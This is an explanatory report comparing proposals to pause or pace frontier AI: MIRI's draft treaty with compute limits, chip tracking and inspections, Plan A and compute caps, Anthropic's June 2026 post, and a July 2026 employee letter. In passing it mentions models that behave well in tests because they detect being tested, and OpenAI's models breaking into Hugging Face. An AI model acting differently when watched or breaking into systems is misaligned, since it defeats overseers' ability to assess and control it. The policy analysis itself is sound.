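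MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares the tools that several plans for halting or restricting AI would need. Every plan requires substantial control over computing power, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting chip manufacture. Most also require developers to secure their models and limit open release, since widespread copies could make control impossible. Most plans rely on tools that are still at an early stage. The paper's urgent recommendations include international tracking of AI hardware, a form of preparation that becomes harder the longer governments delay it.

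### The draft agreement, step by step

In November 2025, Scher, Barnett and two colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer it as an example for negotiators and describe its numbers as guesses. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets no trigger for the halt, which would begin as soon as the treaty came into force.

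The main ban is on large training runs, which the draft measures by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for safety tests, medicine and similar uses |
| Above 10²³, on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

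These limits would stop frontier development immediately. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and his colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

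To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to locate every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned training run on a cluster small enough to escape the rules would be impractically slow.

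The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are so big and use so much power. The four think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Governments would also use compulsory reporting, sales records and whistleblowers, and members would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum.

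Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier because a few companies dominate production. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips.

At the declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. They might use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun the work an operator had declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

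The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues for it here because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. If this continued for five years, about 4 × 10²¹ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, and anyone could do a training run of that size unmonitored. To enforce the restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which makes this laborious but conceivable.

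An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would run the inspections and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but extending that would require the council's agreement. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run in writing, on site.

A country that suspected a breach would first ask the other country for an explanation, due within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A government that took such action would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Countries that had never signed the treaty could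 also be targets.

Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having each country run its own intelligence effort and by allowing any member to take Protective Actions on credible evidence, with a review afterwards. Enforcement between the two main powers would therefore depend heavily on what each could discover about the other and threaten to do.

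The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The paper suggests lifting the restrictions when researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), experts agree that the methods would work on ASI, and a globally monitored project is ready to build ASI cautiously. It says this could take decades.

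### Plan A and caps on research computing

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the group's Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fearing that the other will cut corners. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the American president proposes joint regulation after a series of alarming episodes, because analysts keep warning that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone.

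The plan is milder than MIRI's. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, it would pause development for a couple of years but still allow enough progress for unprecedented economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers".

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States alone. The first is a compulsory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government might enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. The group would start with this option because it is the simplest, then move towards others that would work better but are harder to carry out.

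The group also favours caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. A cap slows the work without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is. Unlike a complete pause, it can also be loosened gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues for letting caps rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody can tell exactly when a pause would be most useful and an early one would prevent people from learning more about the timing.

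Amodei would instead block models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. The AI Futures Project calls a related approach safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group disagrees with Amodei, and Eli Lifland (2026) explains why in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, citing the group's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland writes that the science of risk assessment is too weak for regulators to avoid contested judgements about which models to block.

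A safety case might have to provide very strong evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and may approve it only if the chance is below 0.25%. The evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were dangerous. Good behavior in tests is much weaker evidence than this if the model can often detect that it is being tested. The regulator would then have to block nearly every advanced model or lower the standard.

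Anthropic's experience supports Lifland, since ambiguous test results were one reason the company gave up its old thresholds. But caps also have a drawback, because they slow a careful company as much as a careless one and give neither a reason to improve its safeguards. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. The disagreement is mostly about which method should be the main way to slow development.

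The two methods also suit different views about timing. A cap below what companies already use slows them from the first day, whereas a capability threshold can be set well beyond what current models can do. Amodei, who opposes a pause, prefers thresholds, while people who want to slow down now prefer caps. But a government could legislate a cap that takes effect only after a trigger, which someone who opposes a slowdown today could support.

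### A pause first, and talks afterwards

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. He thinks it should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, possibly modeled on Plan A or MIRI's treaty. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the US government looks for ways to slow China down.

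This plan reverses the usual offer to stop if rivals stop. The United States would pause first, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a promise. But China could prolong the talks while its laboratories narrowed the gap. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Lifland is willing to resume development, which limits the damage but also lets China know that the pause will be short.

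He accepts the gamble because he thinks the safety problem will take far longer to solve than the American lead will last. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks very small. Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland himself thinks very low risk requires many years of slower development, which would probably require a deal with China. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be far too short. The AI Futures Project's model suggests, with high uncertainty, that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

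Pausing immediately gives up part of America's lead for little benefit if Amodei is right about the difficulty. But if the lead was never long enough to make America safe, as Lifland argues, it is reasonable to give up some of it for a chance of agreement.

### Could someone who opposes a pause use the same tools?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing, whether the aim is to monitor, regulate or control them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, come close to arguing for preparation alone. They do not call for a slowdown now, but they want the United States to take steps that would help if automated AI research became dangerous and do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

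The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move resources to other work, such as running models for customers or developing new applications. The government would need to know how the company divided its computing power between research and serving customers. The AI Futures Project would need the same information to enforce a pause tomorrow. The two proposals could use the same inspection system and differ only over when to act on its findings.

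MIRI's tools vary more in how well they would suit someone who opposes a pause today. That person could support a register of chips, research into tamper-resistant hardware, and hotlines between Washington and Beijing, all of which MIRI recommends starting now. They could even support the treaty's inspections of training runs if the limit were far above the largest current run. The research ban is harder to adapt because it would stop ordinary work at AI companies from the first day.

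MIRI's argument against waiting creates a problem for people who want to save a pause for later. An early halt only has to control the training of new models. Once companies have models that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them. Scher and his colleagues expect this to be more intrusive and fear it could become impossible. Keeping the option of a pause in five years therefore requires better verification than pausing today.

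MIRI also places the early steps in a possible sequence of six stages. The sequence begins with joint declarations and limited disclosures about chips, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and reaches the halt in the fourth stage. MIRI calls it hypothetical but also says it builds up to the full agreement. Anyone who fears Volokh's slippery slope can reasonably cite this, although each later stage would still need both governments' consent.

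### Objections about politics and power

Critics doubt that governments would agree to any of these plans. Semafor thought Plan A read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected Amodei's much smaller proposal in September. China's *Global Times* called that proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. That complaint would apply less to MIRI's treaty, which gives China a veto, but the veto would make the treaty harder for Washington to accept. MIRI concedes that the treaty would give up America's technological lead.

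They also concede that the political will does not exist yet. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and want a text ready for that moment. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group, the AI Futures Project, aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion in *Plan A*, and that he hoped others would turn it into a more appealing plan. The day after releasing it, the group published a post suggesting further work, which listed questions about whether the plan was feasible or even desirable. These are reasonable defences of publishing a plan, but they give little reason to expect anyone to adopt it.

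A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions the allocation of computing power, frontier training runs or limits on capabilities, and that Congress may be too slow to pass one in time. If so, that is a good reason to pass the law before anyone needs it and have it take effect only if a specified event occurs.

The objection about power is harder to answer. MIRI's treaty would concentrate AI chips in known places, track researchers and let officials inspect training code. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse this, but argues that the present course is worse because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence would have unrivalled power. It thinks that group might number between one and ten people. MIRI would limit abuse by defining officials' authority narrowly, requiring transparency and involving several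 countries.

This comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because others see the surveillance as certain but the tyranny it would prevent as speculative. The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which could amend it for every member without a vote by the others and approve strikes on countries that had never joined. The authors defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and would allow the council to expand.

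A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked why the American government, once convinced that AI was so dangerous, would not take over the AI companies. The reader doubted that a deal with China could last while private owners controlled the technology. A takeover could give the government the kind of dangerous concentration of power that Plan A is meant to prevent.

### Could a halt become permanent?

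The longer a halt lasts, the more people die whom advanced AI might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

He does not reject every pause. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he writes that under many assumptions, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This is nearly the opposite of MIRI's plan, which would halt development well before AGI.

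A simplified calculation illustrates their disagreement. It assumes that 1% of people alive today die each year and that a successful superintelligence would extend the survivors' lives so much that the years spent waiting hardly matter. If there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, a halt that eliminated the risk would benefit people alive today only if it lasted less than about ten years. At a 50% risk, the limit is about 69 years. MIRI argues that even a 10% risk would justify a halt, which it thinks might last decades. By this calculation, a halt that long would not benefit people alive today if the risk were 10%, though MIRI's leaders believe the risk is far higher.

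The answer also changes if future generations count. *Full speed ahead*, by Olle Häggström, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had warned, when introducing the forum version, that he had left out the view that aims to minimise extinction risk, and that this would matter to an overall judgement. On that view, a delay of decades matters little compared with losing the whole future. But a permanent halt would be a very great loss, because every later generation would miss the benefits too.

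MIRI's authors do not want a permanent halt. Their sequence ends with the safe introduction of superintelligence, and they write that leaders could end the halt early if they came to think a shorter one was acceptable. They chose a framework that could last because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

The treaty's wording makes the halt easier to continue than to end. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions are only suggestions, and leaders might add others, such as solving unemployment or the concentration of power, that could delay the end indefinitely. Members would review the treaty every three years but could loosen it only if both the United States and China agreed. Either country could refuse because it expected to lose the race after a restart, even if the safety problem had been solved.

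With an expiry date, the halt would lapse unless both governments renewed it. The danger is that either government could then restart the race by refusing to renew it, even if nobody had made superintelligence any safer.

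## Anthropic's June 2026 call for an option to pause

MIRI and the AI Futures Project want governments to stop or slow companies like Anthropic. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic asked for some of the same mechanisms in the last five paragraphs of *When AI builds itself*. Most of the post presents evidence that Claude is speeding up the company's research. Readers have variously taken its closing section, "What should we do?", as a call to stop, a request for the option to pause, and a sales pitch.

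### Four claims with different force

Favaro and Clark begin by saying that if it were possible to slow AI effectively, to gain time to deal with its consequences, this would "likely be a good thing". This leans towards recommending a slowdown, because it implies that AI is probably advancing too fast for the world's good. But they add that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. They set no date, so they stop short of a recommendation, though they go further than Dean Ball, who says he does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary.

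Anthropic says the world would benefit from being able to slow or stop AI development for a while if it chose to. This is an argument for preparing for a pause, and someone content with the present pace could agree with it.

The post also commits the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, to studying and helping build the systems that a credible slowdown needs. Developers would use these systems to check that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was using the agreement as cover to get ahead in secret. This work is also preparation, and Anthropic could begin it without waiting for anyone else. The post gives no budget or deadline for it.

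Finally, Anthropic says that if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed or stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This is a very weak conditional commitment. If Anthropic kept training after its rivals had stopped, it could say that it had only made a poor forecast and had not broken its word. Even a small slowdown would satisfy the commitment, and Anthropic does not offer to slow down or pause before others do.

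In *When AI builds itself (Anthropic Institute linkpost)*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter described a much firmer promise, in which Anthropic could give anyone who paid it $100 billion within a week the right to sue if it broke or changed its responsible scaling policy within five years. The price is unrealistic, but a right to sue would give an outsider some power over what Anthropic did. Another commenter found the post heartening and summarised its position as "someone should probably stop us if they can stop everyone".

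The sentence about what Anthropic expects to do makes slowing down depend on what rivals do and whether anyone can check, not on anything an AI model does. Together with the view that more time would probably be good, it suggests that Anthropic would slow down as soon as it could confirm that everyone else was slowing down, even if no new danger had appeared. That is a stronger position than wanting to be able to pause in an emergency. However, Favaro and Clark also write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, so they may have meant to leave the trigger to later negotiations.

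### Hidden training runs and the reward for cheating

Favaro and Clark concede that a pause would be harder to police than most arms control. They distinguish verifying that a party has complied from detecting that it has not, and think that even detection, the lower standard, would be much harder for AI than for other technologies. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Its inputs are general-purpose, so finding a building full of chips does not show what the chips are being used for. Companies would also have an enormous incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

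They do not think this makes verification impossible, and cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But they note that such regimes and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long".

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* responds to the worry about time by proposing to put American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. This would need political will but not years of research. Inspections seem a good answer for known companies, but they do less about a secret project elsewhere. For that, governments would still need the intelligence work and chip tracking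 that MIRI describes.

A pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint pause, but Favaro and Clark expect that it would only change who is in front. They also object that it would not create the wider public deliberation they think is missing. A LessWrong commenter gave a fuller case for staying in front. On this argument, a company that is almost certain AI will kill everyone should stop, since stopping cannot make matters worse. If the company thinks the risk is substantial but well short of certain, and that it is better than its rivals at making AI safe, it may reduce the danger by staying ahead. This works only if its advantage in safety outweighs how much it speeds up the whole industry. The company is badly placed to judge that, and the same commenter suspected that money and power had already affected Anthropic's thinking.

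Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a different step that the leader could take alone. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could still do so. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but a rival using the model could overtake the leader and push the frontier forward. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a company that does should not use its best model to build the next one. Anthropic later adopted a 14-day waiting period, which is a very small concession to that argument.

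### What the headlines made of it

Several outlets reported that Anthropic had called for a pause. Fortune's headline for *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) ended with "and urges a global pause on development". In the article, Nolan wrote that Anthropic advocated a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, a condition the headline left out.

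The mismatch was greater in The Next Web. Its headline was *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, but the article described the proposal as a request that the industry "agree on a brake before it needs one", which means preparing for a pause.

Quartz was more careful, reporting a call for a "coordinated mechanism" that would let developers and governments slow down together and quoting the sentence about the option in full. It correctly added that Anthropic had "stopped short" of calling for an immediate pause by one company, but Anthropic had not called for an immediate joint pause either. The Canadian business site The Logic put the option in the headline of its report, *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development* (Hemmadi, 2026).

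PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* included a condition in its headline, but its text reported that Anthropic would slow down or pause "only if" other laboratories did so verifiably. Anthropic's post has "if" without "only". The difference matters because Anthropic had not ruled out pausing for other reasons, and in November it delayed a training run on its own. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* made the opposite error. Despite its hedged headline, the article began by reporting that Anthropic was urging a "unilateral slowdown", which the post argues against.

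Some journalists made the post sound more cautious than it was by adding a condition for a pause. The headline of the Associated Press story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) ended with "if risks grow". The subheading of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described companies preparing to slow down "if models begin building their own successors". These are sensible guesses about when someone would use the option, but Favaro and Clark had not stated either condition.

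Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion, because it spoke favourably of slowing down while asking only for the ability to do it. Clark was clearer on CNN. In remarks that Quartz quoted, he said that the car had a gas pedal and no brake, and that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option".

### Would anyone agree to it?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies global internet policy, wrote that Anthropic had "resurfaced the call for a pause" from 2023. This misreads Anthropic's text, which called for an option to pause, whereas the 2023 letter asked companies to stop immediately. But most of the group's objections do not depend on this reading, because if no pause could ever work, an option to pause would be worthless.

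The group argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that rival states would neither trust one another nor open their most advanced systems to inspection. It says that even with reliable detection, nobody could enforce the agreement against a powerful government. That last claim is too strong, because the other parties can resume their own work if they notice cheating early enough, and that prospect may be enough to deter it.

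The group's better argument comes from experience. It had campaigned for a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what was needed but could not get rival states to commit. By this argument, the Anthropic Institute's research might be useful but would not solve the hardest part, which is getting states to commit. A reasonable reply is that states have more reason to commit once they know checking is possible, though the group's experience suggests this may not be enough.

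The group also thought Anthropic's warnings would encourage officials to see AI as a weapon, and feared this could do harm even without a pause. It recalled how the American government had tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians. Two days before the post, an executive order had directed federal agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most capable models. Under the accompanying voluntary scheme, developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

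Gordon Goldstein was far more sympathetic in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He called the company "absolutely right" to issue a warning but thought it had understated the barriers to a pause. In his view, no pause would be enforceable without control of the supply chain for AI chips. He also noted that the post never mentions China, although a global pause isn't achievable without Beijing. An agreement among leading laboratories "in multiple countries" could hardly exclude China, so Favaro and Clark may have left it unnamed only out of tact, but they give no reason why the Chinese government would want to join. Goldstein still thought that attempting a pause, however unlikely to succeed, was better than doing nothing.

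Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how its proposed brake would work. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all moved towards stronger review of models.

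### The share offering

Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, and had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) only days before the post appeared. Critics linked the proposal to the offering. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it rhetoric that required nothing of the company and was "perfectly timed for the IPO" (quoted in *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal*, 2026). He thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic for warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead, as though it wanted the government to save people from Anthropic.

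Marcus's charge is stronger against Anthropic's statement that it expected to pause if others did than against its wish for an option to pause. Wanting an option without planning to use it isn't dishonest; people buy fire extinguishers the same way. But a company can easily say it expects to pause if others do when nobody thinks they will. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus also complained of a "bait and switch", because Anthropic warned of losing control of AI but had shown only faster coding under human direction. He still thought Anthropic's argument for slowing research deserved consideration.

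Futurism suspected instead that Anthropic wanted a pause to protect its lead, since it had just overtaken OpenAI in value and many people considered its models the best. This does not fit well with Marcus's view. If a pause would protect Anthropic's lead, the company has a commercial reason to want one, which makes its offer more self-interested but also more likely to be sincere. If the post was only an advertisement for powerful products, it worked even if no one paused.

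Clark explained that the company had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. He told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that he wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, took a middle view that seems about right. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes him as seeing some marketing in the post and "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The timing of the share offering is a good reason to check Anthropic's figures, but it doesn't affect whether an option to pause would be worth having.

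### From the promise to the work

In the post, Anthropic promised to hold conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies over the following months, and to publish what came out of them. The Internet Governance Project asked for an invitation. Anthropic (2026) had already published the Institute's research agenda in May, as *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*. Its four areas were the economic spread of AI, threats and resilience, AI systems in use, and AI-driven research and development, the last of which bears most directly on when a pause might be needed. MINT Research (2026) noted that Anthropic also drew on the post in July, when it endorsed the AI employees' letter.

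In November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which was a practical test of one part of verification. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff worked with internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and had what they called unprecedented access. They still disagreed among themselves on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

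Rivals who had agreed to a slowdown would need to make this kind of estimate about one another, probably with less cooperation. A complete stop to large training runs should be easier to check, because an inspector would only need to know whether a run was under way, not how fast a company's models were improving.

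## The July 2026 letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They asked the US government to help develop tools for controlling the speed of AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

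The letter's request resembles the one Anthropic made in June. But the signatories promised nothing on behalf of their employers, so the letter contains no conditional commitment.

### What the signatories wrote

The statement has fewer than 200 words. The signatories begin by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future, though nobody can guarantee it. They then say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities then improving faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Someone who thinks today's models are safe enough can agree with this warning, because it concerns an acceleration that may not have happened yet. The signatories mention neither the Hugging Face break-in nor human extinction.

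Next they say that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The words "may" and "option" make this easier to accept, since a person could sign whether they put the chance of ever needing more time at 5% or 95%.

The signatories then write that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) took this as an admission that no company or country will slow down unilaterally, a stronger claim than the letter makes. A company under pressure can still hold back, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run in November.

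The signers end with one request, that the US government "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to use the tools. The letter is a little unclear about what the tools would control. Strictly, automated AI development means research that AI systems carry out themselves, but the sentence before the request refers to "frontier-wide progress", which is much broader.

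The request builds on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this phrase was a pitch to the White House, because it attached the request to an existing policy. By then the government could already hold back releases as well as monitor them. Nolan reported that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signatories wanted tools that would work earlier, while companies were still developing a model.

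The letter includes almost none of the five parts of a usable pause. It doesn't say what would trigger a pause, who would judge whether the trigger had been met, when development could resume, or how anyone would verify compliance. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress also noted that it doesn't say what form an intervention would take. thezvi thought including such details would have been a serious mistake. He is probably right, since the signatories wanted an international effort to work them out, and each detail would have given somebody a reason not to sign. But readers worried about an unwarranted pause can't learn from the letter who could order one.

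### A disclaimer from outside the letter

In his post, thezvi describes the letter as "not a call to change the pace of development now", which is the clearest statement that it does not recommend a slowdown. These words appear to be his own summary and are not in the letter, but a reader could easily mistake them for part of it because he placed them directly below its text and signature line.

The summary is fair. Nolan also wrote that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the moment, and The Decoder wrote that it called for neither a stop nor a pause. The letter does not meet the first of the three tests set out earlier, which requires a recommendation to set a time for stopping or slowing down.

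The letter did not ask for a slowdown, but it did not oppose one either. The signatories did not say whether the present pace was acceptable or too fast. Someone could therefore sign it as a first step towards a slowdown beginning the next day, or as a precaution while opposing any slowdown that year.

Some readers missed the distinction. Gold's (2026) CNN story was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and she opened it by reporting that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Her second paragraph correctly described the letter as a request for tools. The Next Web, whose headline had misdescribed Anthropic's June post, described the letter correctly.

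### Who signed and who endorsed it

The number of signatures rose quickly. A plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's page showed 1,171 on 29 July, and thezvi gave 1,224 in a post the day after publication. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

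Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi quotes his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to have signed as OpenAI's, and five times as likely as Google's. The Google figure is the least reliable because thezvi treats 10,219 as the size of DeepMind alone, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. If he is right about the headcount, the true share for DeepMind is lower than 1.9%.

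About 4% of the three companies' staff had signed by then. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, because the letter had been public for less than a day and some may not have seen it. thezvi also points out that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. He considers SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the only conspicuous absence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. In its statement to Gold, it added that the tools should include "the ability to slow" AI development, which the letter only implies.

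Meta declined to comment. Its chief scientist had signed the letter, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported.

Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the language of the employees' letter, according to Axios. OpenAI might one day have to slow down itself, so its involvement may have made the wording milder, but it also makes it harder for the company to reject the tools later.

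### Preparing, recommending and disagreeing

Dean Ball gave the clearest example of preparing for a slowdown without recommending one when he said it would be negligent to have no plan. He added that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, so the work need not wait for a worldwide agreement. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reasoned similarly that coordinating a change of pace may prove necessary, would be hard, and takes preparation, so he thought it "obviously good" to have the option.

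Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave the fullest version of this argument in one of the 70 public comments that akrolsmir copied. She called pacing a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure that society may never need, and warned that a badly designed version could do more harm than good. She still wanted to start designing it now, because nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. She distinguished building the capacity from "deciding when, or whether, to use it", and said that the decision would require rigorous evidence and broad international consensus. Those conditions would protect against a hasty pause, but the need for consensus could also let one reluctant power block a necessary one.

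Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, had more drastic measures in mind. He wrote that in the near future "we may urgently want" an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, and that it was prudent to try to build the trust and infrastructure for either. He was still preparing for these measures rather than recommending them, since he said "may" and set no date, but his comment shows that the option could include an indefinite ban.

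Other signatories doubted that anyone should slow down yet, or feared the consequences if they did:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the pace of development was dangerous yet. He thought automated research could make it so over the next couple of years, and called having the option a "no-brainer".
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. He signed because, if somebody does attempt it, he would rather they had researched it first than improvised in a crisis.
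- Vie McCoy of OpenAI was not in favour of stopping, and promised to fight to make sure that a pause did not last forever.

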